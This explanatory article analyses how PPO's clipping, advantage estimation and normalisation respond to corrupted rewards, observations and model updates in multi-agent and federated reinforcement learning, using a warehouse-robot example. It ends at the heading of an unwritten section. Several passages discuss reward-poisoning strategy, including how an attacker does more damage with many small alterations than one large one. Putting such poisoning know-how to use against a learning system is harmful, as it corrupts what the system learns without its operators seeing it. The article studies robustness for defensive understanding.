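# PPO as the Local Learner in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and What Its Clipping Does Against Corrupted Data

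## How PPO works, how several agents each run it, and what counts as corrupted data

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, a way for a program to improve its behaviour by trial and error, using numerical rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented it as a simpler way to get the benefits of earlier methods that restricted how much behaviour could change in one update. PPO builds that restriction into the quantity it maximises, using a technique called clipping.

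Many learning systems contain several agents, such as the characters of one team in a computer game, robots in one building, or devices in different places that train a common model without pooling their data. Often each agent runs PPO on its own experience. PPO is then the system's local learner, the algorithm that turns one agent's data into that agent's update. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, credit PPO and similar algorithms with several landmark systems, including OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2.

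A false reward, whether from a sensor error or from tampering, enters such a system through PPO's update. Clipping is a limited safeguard because it restrains how far a batch of data, good or bad, can push an agent's behaviour in one update, but it does not ensure that the push is in the right direction.

### States, rewards and advantages

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a warehouse. At a junction it can turn into the side aisle, which leads to the loading bay in two moves, or into the main aisle, which takes four. The robot's position is its state, s, and the turn it makes is its action, a. After every action it receives a reward, r, of −1, plus 10 if that action delivers the parcel. The robot's policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. At the junction, it gives each aisle a probability of 0.5.

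The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the trip. From the junction, the return is −1 + 9 = 8 through the side aisle and −1 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 6 through the main aisle. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual formal framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives l steps later is multiplied by γˡ. The warehouse example uses γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

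The value of a state is the average return the policy earns from there, which at the junction is 7. The advantage A of an action is the return after that action minus this average, so it is +1 for the side aisle and −1 for the main aisle. A real learner doesn't know these numbers, so PPO trains two neural networks, an actor that represents the policy and a critic (or value function, V) that predicts the value of a state. It estimates advantages from the recorded rewards and the critic's predictions.

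Advantages steer the learning. In the plain policy gradient method, from which PPO descends, the update follows the average over all samples of

∇ log π(a | s) · A

where ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the network's weights that makes the recorded action more probable. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that this term raises an action's probability if and only if its advantage is positive. The size of A sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction, and a corrupted reward can alter both.

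### One iteration

Each PPO iteration starts with a fixed policy. N actors (copies of the agent, usually in parallel simulators) each follow it for T time steps and record the states, actions, rewards and the probability the policy gave each action. The batch holds N × T samples.

PPO next estimates an advantage for every sample. Its usual method is generalised advantage estimation, which builds on the error in the critic's prediction across a single step, the temporal-difference residual:

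δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The residual is positive if the reward plus the value of the next state exceeds what the critic predicted for the present one. The estimator adds up the residuals from step t onwards with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

PPO ends the sum at the last of the T recorded steps and uses the critic's value for the final state in place of all later rewards. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic.

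Suppose the robot turns into the side aisle and delivers its parcel. If the critic correctly values the junction at 7 and the side aisle at 9, the two residuals are −1 + 9 − 7 = 1 and 9 + 0 − 9 = 0, so the estimated advantage of the turn is 1 for any λ. If the critic wrongly values the side aisle at 5, the residuals become −1 + 5 − 7 = −3 and 9 + 0 − 5 = 4. With λ = 0 the estimate is −3, and PPO would learn to avoid the better route. With λ = 1 the estimate is −3 + 4 = 1, which is correct because the critic's error about the side aisle cancels out. With λ = 0.95 the estimate is −3 + 0.95 × 4 = 0.8.

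A high λ makes the advantage estimate noisier, because the estimate includes every later reward and so all the chance events of one trip. In their paper on advantage estimation, Schulman and colleagues nevertheless consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more data averages out noise, while a learner with a biased estimate can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

The same formula determines how a false reward spreads. An error of 10 in one recorded reward adds 10 to the estimated advantage of the action at that step, and 10 × (γλ)ˡ to that of the action l steps earlier. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the error in the estimate ten steps earlier is still 5.4.

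With the advantages in hand, PPO starts to change the policy. It splits the batch at random into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each. A full pass through the batch is an epoch, and PPO makes several, so 2,048 samples in minibatches of 64 yield 320 gradient steps over ten epochs. The plain policy gradient method takes one step per sample, and Schulman and colleagues, in the PPO paper, warn that repeated steps on the same data with its objective often lead to destructively large changes. PPO therefore keeps track of how far the policy has moved since it collected the batch. For each sample it computes the probability ratio

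ρ = π′(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π is the policy that collected the data and π′ is the updated one. If the updated policy turns into the side aisle with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, ρ is 1.2 for that sample. PPO then maximises

the mean over samples of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function returns ρ if ρ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that interval. The clip range ε is commonly 0.2.

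For the turn into the side aisle, with A = 1, both expressions inside the minimum equal 1.1 at ρ = 1.1. At ρ = 1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7, the unclipped expression is 1.4 and the clipped one is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, the same as at ρ = 1.2, so this sample provides no further incentive to raise the probability. At ρ = 0.6 the expressions are 0.6 and 0.8, and the minimum is 0.6, so the objective reflects the full effect of a move in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues call this a pessimistic bound, since clipping ignores a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective. Which direction counts as wrong depends on the sign of A, and hence on the recorded rewards.

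At the first gradient step of an iteration, every ratio is 1, so the clipped and unclipped expressions are equal. Clipping can affect a sample only after earlier steps on the same batch have changed the policy.

The critic learns from the same batch. PPO reduces the squared error (V(s) − target)², where the target for a state is usually the estimated advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. If the actor and the critic share a network, PPO maximizes a single objective, which is the clipped term minus a coefficient times the critic's error, plus a small entropy bonus that keeps the policy random enough to keep exploring. Implementations often also rescale the advantages, cap the size of the gradient and clip the change in the critic's predictions.

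PPO then discards the batch, and the updated policy collects the next one. Any false samples are gone, but their effect on the weights of both networks remains, and a distorted critic distorts the advantages of later batches. The next iteration also measures ρ against the updated policy. If three successive iterations each raised an action's probability by 20 per cent, it would go from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.86 without any single ratio leaving the clip range. Clipping restrains each iteration separately, so it doesn't limit how far a persistent bias can move the policy over many iterations.

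### What clipping replaced

Clipping took the place of an explicit constraint. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proposed the method of that name (TRPO), which also maximises the mean of ρA, without the clip, as an estimate of what a new policy would gain. The estimate has a built-in flaw: it relies on the states that the old policy visited, and a new policy visits others. It is therefore trustworthy only near the old policy. The TRPO paper contains a proof of how fast the trust should fall:

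return of the new policy ≥ estimated return − C × D, with C = 4γAₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)²

Aₘₐₓ is the largest absolute advantage, and D is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies in any state. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a learner maximises the right-hand side at every iteration, its policy never gets worse.

This penalty is too severe in practice, because with γ = 0.99 and Aₘₐₓ = 1, C comes to 39,600, which permits only tiny steps. TRPO therefore sets a fixed limit on the divergence instead, and it limits the average over states because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. According to the textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each update uses the conjugate gradient method to find an approximate direction that accounts for the curvature of the divergence, then a backtracking line search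 to shorten the step until the new policy satisfies the limit.

PPO has the same aim as TRPO but needs only ordinary gradient steps and a few changed lines in a standard policy gradient program. It also works with networks that TRPO cannot handle, such as those with random noise or with weights shared by the actor and critic. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues also describe a variant that subtracts a KL penalty from the objective and adjusts the penalty's weight after every iteration. The weight doubles if the divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target and halves if the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5. "PPO" usually means the clipped version, as it does here.

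TRPO checks a proposed step against its limit before accepting it, while basic PPO only removes the incentive to go further and doesn't check the step afterwards. Both methods are vulnerable to corrupted rewards. TRPO's proof assumes exact advantages, so it guarantees improvement only on the rewards those advantages describe. If the recorded rewards are false, even a learner that met every condition of the proof would steadily improve at the wrong task.

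### Three ways for several agents to use PPO

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a single state, but each agent receives only its own local observation and chooses its action based on that. The agents' joint action determines one team reward, which every agent receives.

Independent PPO (IPPO) is the most direct way to train such a team. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which each agent computes its own advantages, using a critic that predicts value from that agent's local observations, and maximises its own clipped objective. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing because the others are learning too.

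One agent's bad data can then affect another agent through behaviour. Suppose two robots share the warehouse, and a faulty sensor rewards the second for standing still in the side aisle. The side aisle now involves long waits, so the first robot learns to avoid it. The first robot's own records are all accurate, so no inspection of its batch would find an error.

The independent agents of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues all learn from the same team reward. Each uses it to compute its own residuals, so one false reward affects every agent's advantages. The agents also share one set of actor weights and one set of critic weights. Yu and colleagues do the same when the agents have identical observation and action spaces. With shared weights, one agent's bad samples also change the network its teammates use to act.

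Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs from IPPO in its critic. Yu and colleagues use the name for PPO with a critic that receives information no single agent has, such as the full state of a game, while each actor still uses its local observation. This is possible because the agents need the critic only during training. Researchers call this scheme centralised training with decentralised execution.

With a critic of this kind, one agent's corrupted observation can affect the other agents through the critic, unlike in IPPO with separate critics. In one set of test environments that provides no global state, Yu and colleagues join all the agents' local observations into one input for the critic. One agent's corrupted observation then changes V(s), which enters every agent's residuals, so the advantages of teammates with correct observations can change in size or sign. A false team reward affects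 every agent here too, both by changing their advantages directly and by shifting the targets of the critic they all depend on.

Federated learning was developed to train models on private data from mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving the data on the phones, training models there, and repeatedly averaging only the models. Federated reinforcement learning extends the idea to agents that gather their own experience. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into a horizontal and a vertical form. In the horizontal form, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) defines it, participants have the same states and actions but separate environments, like identical robots in different warehouses. In the vertical form, participants have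 different views of one environment. PPO as a local learner belongs mainly to the horizontal form.

Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, spell out how a round proceeds. A server broadcasts a global model to n participants. Each starts from that model, takes a number of local steps on its own experience, and sends back its new actor and, with an algorithm such as PPO, its new critic. The server combines the submissions, in the simplest case by taking the mean of each weight:

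θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

The server then broadcasts the result and the next round begins. Some versions give more weight to participants that contribute more data.

Horizontal participants act in separate environments, so one robot's bad behavior cannot block another's aisle. Corruption spreads between them through the averaged weights. If four participants submit the values 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 10 for the same weight, the mean is 2.59, and all four resume training from there. When a participant runs PPO correctly on false rewards, those rewards at least pass through the clipped objective before they affect the weights it sends. A participant that edits its model just before sending it bypasses PPO, so its clip range does not limit what the server receives.

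Cheruiyot and colleagues distinguish these systems from decentralised ones, which have no server. In a decentralised system, each agent passes parameters to its neighbours in a network, and a bad update spreads the same way. Results about ordinary federated learning do not automatically apply to either kind of system because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* explains, classical analyses assume that each participant's data come from a fixed distribution, but a reinforcement learner's data change whenever its policy does.

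### Kinds of corruption

Corruption can affect different parts of the data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they alter the state or observation, the action, the reward, or the model itself. For groups of PPO learners, three targets matter most:

- A false reward enters the residuals, and through them the advantages and the critic's targets.
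- A false observation affects the choice of action as well as the critic's prediction, so the agent may do the wrong thing and then misjudge what it did.
- An altered model update enters after the local learner has finished, at the point where agents combine their parameters.

Ma and colleagues make a related distinction between poisoning a participant's training data and manipulating the model it submits. Poisoning the data can be easier. In one of their scenarios, the attacker buys a device that takes part in the federation, then feeds false signals to its sensors.

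When the corruption happens matters because PPO clips only during training. Reward poisoning, the deliberate alteration of the rewards a learner receives, happens during training and can change the weights. After deployment the weights are normally fixed, so there is no training batch and no ratio to clip. If an attacker feeds false observations to a deployed policy, clipping can affect the outcome only through how it shaped the policy during training.

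Corruption can come from noise, a consistent fault or an attacker. Noise that averages to zero and is independent of the agent's actions leaves the expected advantages unchanged but makes the estimates less precise. A consistent fault, even an unintended one, can change which option looks best. If the warehouse sensor adds 2 to every reward, the side aisle, with two moves, returns 12 and the main aisle, with four, returns 14, which reverses the order of the two routes. An attacker can look for such reversals and adapt the alterations as the learner changes. The worst case in distributed systems is a Byzantine participant, which need not follow the protocol and may send arbitrary or malicious updates.

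Two corrupted data sets can also contain a similar amount of error in different patterns. Theorists usually describe the amount by the corrupted fraction, which is the share of samples, episodes or participants that are corrupted, or by an attack budget, which limits how much or how often the attacker may alter the data. Ma and colleagues limit the distance between the true and the altered data. In their reward attack, the vector of changes has a length equal to the budget. With 100 rewards and a budget of 1, the attacker could change one reward by 1, or change every reward by 0.1 for a total change of 10.

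Some errors are rare and large, such as one delivery in a thousand being recorded as −1,000. Natural noise can produce similar errors if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Small, frequent errors are harder to notice because no single reward looks strange. If every trip through the side aisle is recorded as 3 worse than it was, its return falls from 8 to 5, below the main aisle's 6, and each trip wrongly suggests that the main aisle is better. A robust estimator is a statistic, such as the median, that a few extreme values cannot move far. It will largely disregard the −1,000, but it does not help when an error affects every reward, because shifting every reward in a batch by 0.1 also shifts the median by 0.1.

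## What clipping does to a corrupted reward in the policy update

### One false reward, many false advantages

Generalised advantage estimation passes an error in one reward back to earlier actions, and with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 each step back multiplies it by 0.9405. If a faulty sensor adds an amount c to one reward in the middle of a long trip, the changes to the advantages add up to

c × (1 + 0.9405 + 0.9405² + …) = c / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 16.8c

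An error of 10 therefore adds about 168 units of false advantage to the batch. Roughly half of it goes to the action with the false reward and the ten actions before it, and 95 per cent goes to that action and the 49 before it. An error at the tenth step of a trip can affect only ten actions, so the total is 7.7c.

These actions gain credit whether or not they had anything to do with the error. A robot that receives a false +10 while it waits at a charging point will tend to repeat the turns that took it there. How far the error spreads also depends on λ. A high λ makes the advantage estimate less sensitive to an inaccurate critic, but at λ = 1 the total error rises to 100c. At λ = 0 the whole error stays on one action, although the critic then learns from it and carries it into later iterations.

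Some large alterations to the reward do almost no harm. Schulman and colleagues, in their paper on advantage estimation, use a known result about reward shaping: adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state and s′ is the next state, leaves the true advantages unchanged. In the warehouse, with γ = 1, a sensor could do this by adding 3 when the robot enters the side aisle and subtracting 3 when it leaves. The estimated advantage of the turn changes by only 3 − 0.95 × 3 = 0.15, even before the critic has adjusted. A sensor that adds the 3 but never subtracts it changes the estimate by 3, although it alters the rewards by half as much in total.

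Because PPO reuses the same advantages in every epoch, each false one enters ten gradient steps if there are ten epochs.

### The gradient of one sample

Inside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the clipped and unclipped expressions in PPO's objective are equal, and for one sample their gradient is A∇ρ. Since ∇ρ = ρ∇ log π′(a | s), this comes to

ρA · ∇ log π′(a | s)

which is the plain policy gradient with the weight ρA in place of A. Outside the band, the result depends on the sign of A. Take a positive advantage. If ρ is above 1 + ε, the clipped expression is smaller, and because it is a constant its gradient is zero. If ρ is below 1 − ε, the unclipped expression is smaller, and the weight is still ρA. For a negative advantage the two sides change places.

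| Weight on ∇ log π′(a given s) | ρ below 1 − ε | ρ inside the band | ρ above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | ρA | ρA | 0 |
| Negative advantage | 0 | ρA | ρA |

So a sample loses its gradient only when its ratio has left the band in the direction its advantage favours. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) derives the same cases and reports that the clipped expression performed extremely badly without the minimum. Without the minimum, a sample whose ratio has left the band in the opposite direction has no gradient to bring it back.

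When data is false, the minimum also keeps gradients that should be removed. Suppose an action is bad, one of its samples has a falsely positive advantage, and the clean samples have already lowered ρ to 0.7. The false sample still pushes the action's probability up, with weight 0.7A.

Clipping does very little to limit the size of that weight. Inside a band of 0.8 to 1.2, ρ can change it by at most 20 per cent, while corruption can make A a thousand times its true value. Whether clipping acts on a sample depends on ρ and the sign of A, but not on A's size. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) found in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* that advantages become heavy-tailed even in ordinary training, and they point out that none of PPO's clipping devices directly targets outliers in the advantages.

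Clipping is inactive at the first gradient step, so every sample is weighted by its full advantage A. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, 2020) point out that the length of this step depends only on the steepness of the objective. A large false advantage makes the objective steeper.

### Ten samples of one action

Suppose the robot took the same action in the same state ten times. The action is a bad one, and nine samples have the correct advantage of −1. A corrupted reward has turned the tenth into +100. Leave out advantage normalisation for now and set ε to 0.2. All ten samples share one ratio ρ, so the objective is easy to write down:

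- For ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 it is 9.1ρ, because the mean advantage is (100 − 9) / 10 = 9.1.
- For ρ above 1.2 it is (120 − 9ρ) / 10. The false sample has lost its gradient, and the nine clean ones still pull downwards.
- For ρ below 0.8 it is (100ρ − 7.2) / 10. Here the clean samples have lost their gradient and the false one has not.

The objective reaches its maximum at ρ = 1.2, so PPO raises the probability of a bad action, but raising it by more than 20 per cent does not improve the objective further.

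Any corrupted value above 9 puts the objective's peak at 1.2. With X in place of 100, the slope inside the band is (X − 9) / 10, which is positive whenever X exceeds 9, so the peak stays at 1.2 even if X is a million. At X = 5 the slope is −0.4 and the objective peaks at 0.8, so the update goes the right way despite the error. In general, the false advantage has to outweigh the sum of the clean ones for the same action to reverse the update. This makes the update for a rarely sampled action easy to corrupt. If the batch held only the false sample, any positive value would be enough.

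Without clipping, the objective is 9.1ρ everywhere, so it rises with ρ until the action's probability reaches 1. For an action that starts at probability 0.01, ρ could reach 100.

The median of the ten advantages is −1, so an update based on the median would correctly lower the action's probability. Garg and colleagues propose applying a version of this idea to gradients. They divide the samples into blocks, average the gradients within each block, and take the geometric median of the averages (the point with the smallest total distance to them). If the ten advantages are split into five pairs, four pairs average −1 and one averages 49.5, so the median of the averages is −1.

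The median is not always safer than the mean, though. Suppose an action really does fail nine times out of ten and earn +100 the tenth time. It produces the same ten numbers, but its true average is +9.1, so the mean gives the right direction and the median the wrong one. Nothing in the batch distinguishes a genuine +100 from a corrupted one, so a learner that uses the median to protect against corruption can also miss rare, large, genuine rewards.

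A different objective can change the answer too. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, start from the observation that, for a single sample confined to the band, the best ratio is 1 + ε or 1 − ε depending only on the sign of A. They replace clipping with a quadratic penalty,

ρA − |A| (ρ − 1)² / (2ε)

which peaks at that ratio and pulls the policy back from either side. Applied to the ten samples, it peaks at ρ = 1 + 0.2 × 91/109 ≈ 1.17, which is still the wrong direction. For comparison they also examine an objective in which the size of A plays no part and every sample pulls equally towards its own end of the band. That one peaks at the average of the ten targets, (9 × 0.8 + 1.2) / 10 = 0.84, the right direction. Xie and colleagues designed both objectives to keep ratios under control, not to resist corruption, and they prefer the one that uses the size of the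 advantages because it does better on the quantity they want to maximise.

### When the policy overshoots the band

The objective peaks at ρ = 1.2, but whether the policy stops there depends on the gradient steps. Suppose the state has only two actions and the policy has one adjustable number θ for it, with the probability of the bad action equal to 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, where this probability is 0.5. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate (the factor that turns a gradient into a step) of 0.1 and a false advantage of +100, the first step moves θ to 0.455 and ρ to 1.22, just outside the band. With a false advantage of +1,000, it moves θ to 4.96, the probability to 0.993 and ρ to 1.99.

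From then on the false sample has no gradient, and the nine clean ones push the probability down. But at 0.993 a change in θ hardly changes the probability, so the gradient on θ is small, and ρ is still about 1.98 after 320 steps. Common implementations use an optimiser that rescales its steps and also cap the size of the gradient. Both make a jump like this less likely, but they are separate from clipping the ratio.

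A sample's ratio can also keep moving away from 1 after clipping has removed its own gradient. Wang and colleagues prove that if a sample is already outside the band and the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that would push its ratio further out, any small enough step along that gradient does so. Samples share the same network weights, so similar samples can easily push each other's ratios outwards. An optimiser with momentum can do the same because it keeps part of its earlier steps. A corrupted reward seems likely to create this condition, since advantage estimation gives the same false credit to a run of neighbouring actions in similar states. Ratios do leave the band in ordinary training, and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) reports that they grow with the number of epochs.

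Keeping the ratio inside the band constrains the policy less than it appears to, because the ratio covers only the recorded action. Wang and colleagues show that with three or more actions, the KL divergence between the old and new policies can be infinite while the recorded action's ratio stays in the band. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the recorded action can keep its 0.5 while the other two go to 0.5 and 0. Xie and colleagues consider this an extreme case that depends on a single data point. They note that over many samples, half the average of |ρ − 1| equals the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves between actions. If every action's ratio in a state stays within 0.2 of 1, at most a tenth of the probability can move. This limits what a corrupted batch can do, provided the batch covers the actions and the ratios stay within the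 band that clipping is meant to enforce.

### How many iterations a false signal needs

Clipping restrains each iteration separately, so the effect of a persistent false reward depends on how many iterations it lasts. For example, a probability must grow by a factor of 50 to rise from 0.01 to 0.5. If the ratio stays within the clip range at ε = 0.2, this takes at least 22 iterations, since 1.2²¹ is about 46 and 1.2²² is about 55. The table gives the minimum for other clip ranges and for the reverse change.

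| ε | Iterations from 0.01 to 0.5 | Iterations from 0.5 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 42 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 11 |

Training runs are usually much longer. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots for one million steps, with 2,048 steps per iteration, or about 488 iterations. Xie and colleagues ran ten million steps with the same batch size, or almost 4,900 iterations. A fault that lasted for 5 per cent of the shorter run would have time to make a nearly unused action the robot's usual choice. With ε cut to 0.05, the fault would need to last for 17 per cent of that run to have the same effect, but the learner would also pick up correct behaviour more slowly. The clip range affects how fast a persistent false signal moves the policy, but not where the policy ends up.

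Because the limit is a ratio, it allows the smallest absolute changes for rare actions. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an action with probability 0.08, which can gain at most 0.016 in one iteration at ε = 0.2. They study language models, where an action is the choice of the next word fragment, and consider this a defect because the model is too slow to learn good but unusual choices. They propose widening the allowed range for rare actions. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) limits the absolute change in the recorded action's probability, which has a similar effect. With that limit at 0.2, raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes three iterations, instead of 22 under the ratio limit. Neither paper considers false rewards, but a rule that lets the probability of a good rare action rise quickly does the same for a falsely rewarded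 one.

The ratio limit is loose for common actions. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an action whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, inside the band, although almost a fifth of the probability has moved. Corruption can therefore change the policy faster by penalising a common action. Suppose a state has two actions, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and a fault penalises the common one. If each iteration reaches the lower edge of the band, the common action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.79, 0.63, 0.51 and 0.41, so the rare action's probability passes 0.5 in four iterations.

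In the first of those iterations the rare action's ratio is about 21, far above the clipping limit of 1.2, but often no gradient pushes it back down. If the batch has no sample of the rare action, PPO never computes that ratio. If it has some, and the critic has already learned the false rewards, their advantages are positive, because exact advantages average to zero under the policy. Samples with positive advantages have no gradient above 1.2, so they don't lower the ratio. Four iterations is a minimum, and a real learner would probably need more, because an up-to-date critic's baseline is an average that consists mostly of the common action, which keeps that action's advantage small.

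Recovery after the fault ends can be slower than the damage. If the fault has reduced a good action's probability to 0.01 in a state that the robot visits ten times per batch, about nine batches in ten will contain no sample of that action, so evidence in its favour seldom appears. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) argue in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO explores too little after a bad initialisation and can get stuck in poor local optima. They do not examine corruption, but a policy that has learned from false rewards for 20 iterations is in much the same position as one with a bad start.

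### Rare large errors and frequent small ones

Within one iteration, the objective inside the band depends only on the mean advantage, so it doesn't matter how the error is distributed across samples. In the earlier example of ten clean samples of −1, adding 10.1 to one sample raises the mean to +0.01, and so does adding 1.01 to each. Either way, the objective peaks at ρ = 1.2. The median stays at −1 with the single large error but rises to +0.01 with the ten small ones, so using it in place of the mean would protect only against the first.

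The clearest benefit of clipping is that it keeps the size of a single outlier from mattering beyond one iteration. If the step stops at the edge of the band, an outlier of +100 raises the probability from 0.5 to at most 0.6, and PPO can bring it down to 0.48 if the next batch is clean. A small error that recurs in every batch can accumulate, because there are no clean batches to undo it.

As a rough model, suppose every iteration takes the ratio all the way to one edge of the band. An iteration that goes the wrong way then multiplies a bad action's probability by 1.2, and one that goes the right way multiplies it by 0.8. The probability grows in the long run only if more than about 55 per cent of iterations go the wrong way. If the fault instead suppresses a good action, that action's probability shrinks in the long run once more than about 45 per cent of iterations go the wrong way. Under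 these assumptions, the outcome depends on how many iterations go the wrong way and not on the size of the errors.

An attacker with a limited total budget therefore wastes it by making one huge alteration. Changing a single advantage from −1 to 100 uses 101 units of the budget and pushes the policy in the wrong direction for one iteration. The same 101 units are enough for ten alterations of 10.1, each of which reverses the update in a separate iteration. Ten such iterations multiply an action's probability by 6.2, compared with 1.2 for one iteration.

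Batch size also affects how often a PPO batch contains a false reward. If one reward in a thousand is false, about 12 per cent of batches of 128 samples contain at least one, compared with 87 per cent of batches of 2,048. In a large warehouse, these errors mostly affect different states and actions each time, whereas a fault at one particular shelf affects the same ones every time.

### What advantage normalisation changes

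Without normalisation, an outlier reward directly affects only the actions whose advantage estimates include it, though it can affect others through shared weights. Most PPO programs normalise advantages, which spreads the outlier's direct effect to every action in the minibatch. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common practice of subtracting the minibatch mean from each advantage and dividing by the minibatch standard deviation before each gradient step.

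Take 100 samples, with 50 advantages of +1, 49 of −1, and one that corruption has turned into 1,000. The mean is 10.01 and the standard deviation is 99.5. After normalisation:

| Advantage before | Number of samples | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.95 |
| +1 | 50 | −0.09 |
| −1 | 49 | −0.11 |

Normalisation shrinks the outlier from 1,000 to 9.95, and no larger value could take it past √99 ≈ 9.95, because a normalised value in a group of n can never exceed √(n − 1). Normalisation therefore limits the weight of a single sample, which ratio clipping cannot do. But normalised advantages sum to zero, and all 99 clean samples are now negative, including the 50 good actions, so the one false sample weighs as much as the other 99 together. The gap between a good and a bad action has also fallen from 2 to 0.02. The good actions turn negative once the outlier exceeds 99, because the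 mean then passes 1. An outlier of 10 leaves the signs unchanged.

How much the flipped signs matter is debatable. *SeeUPO* (2026) proves for its own objective that normalising over a whole batch leaves the best policy unchanged, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive constant do not move the maximum. The argument holds when the samples cover the actions evenly. Suppose the 50 good samples and the 49 bad ones come from the two actions of a single state, each with probability 0.5, and the outlier comes from another state. Both groups of samples now lower the probability of their own action, but the bad samples do so slightly more strongly. The first step therefore still favours the good action, at about one hundredth of its normal strength, so the harm in that state is slower learning.

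In a continuous environment, the robot may visit each state just once, so the batch may contain no sample of the alternative action. A good action with a normalised advantage of −0.09 then becomes less likely, unless the network's generalisation from neighbouring states makes up for it. Because the advantage has changed sign, clipping removes this sample's gradient when the probability ratio is below 0.8 instead of above 1.2. Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the mean can turn a positive advantage negative and so hinder exploration.

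Normalising each minibatch separately limits some of the damage. With 2,048 samples in minibatches of 64, the outlier sits in one of the 32 minibatches in each epoch, so over ten epochs it distorts ten of the 320 gradient steps, and it can have a weight of up to √63 ≈ 7.9 in each of them. Normalising the whole batch at once would allow a weight of up to 45, and a large enough outlier would shrink the clean signal in all 320 steps.

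Normalisation can either remove or magnify small, frequent errors. If corruption adds 0.1 to every advantage in the batch, subtracting the mean removes it completely. If the error affects only certain actions, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify it. Suppose the policy is nearly optimal, so that all the true advantages are 0, and a fault adds 0.02 to the advantages of half the samples. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.01, so the normalised advantages are +1 and −1. Without normalisation, the error would barely have moved the policy, but it is now as large as a real learning signal would be.

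Qi and colleagues describe this problem for ordinary estimation noise. Near the optimum, the advantages and the updates should shrink, but normalisation scales the advantages back up to full size. When they removed normalisation in a small experiment that trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on separate contest problems improved. This fits their explanation, but they used a variant of PPO with a different clipping rule and did not test false rewards.

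Other tests with clean rewards gave mixed results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that normalisation improved PPO on some simulated robot tasks and made it worse on others, and interprets it as a step size that changes during training. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that it hurt agents learning to navigate to a given point. The suggested causes are gradient spikes early in training, when the standard deviation is tiny, and poor estimates of the mean and deviation from single minibatches later. One remedy the researchers tried was to keep the deviation from falling below 1. This would make the 0.02 error above harmless, but it would not help with the outlier of 1,000, which makes the deviation too large.

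*Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) proposes a normalisation that rescales the positive and negative advantages separately until both groups have the same average size, which cannot flip an advantage's sign. In the batch of 100, the good actions would stay positive. But the outlier would raise the positive group's average to 20.6, so after rescaling each good action would have only a twentieth of the weight of each bad one.

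*Muesli* (2021) introduces a policy optimisation method that clips the advantages instead of the probability ratio. In tests on two Atari games, multiplying the advantages by anything from a thousandth to a thousand hardly affected its performance, while a version without the clipping got worse quickly as the scale grew. Scaling every advantage equally is a gentler test than corrupting one, but clipping could also help with a single corrupted advantage. If the advantages in the ten-sample batch are limited to the range from −1 to 1, the false +100 becomes +1, the sum is −8, and the update lowers the probability of the bad action.

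## How the value function and the other safeguards respond to a corrupted reward

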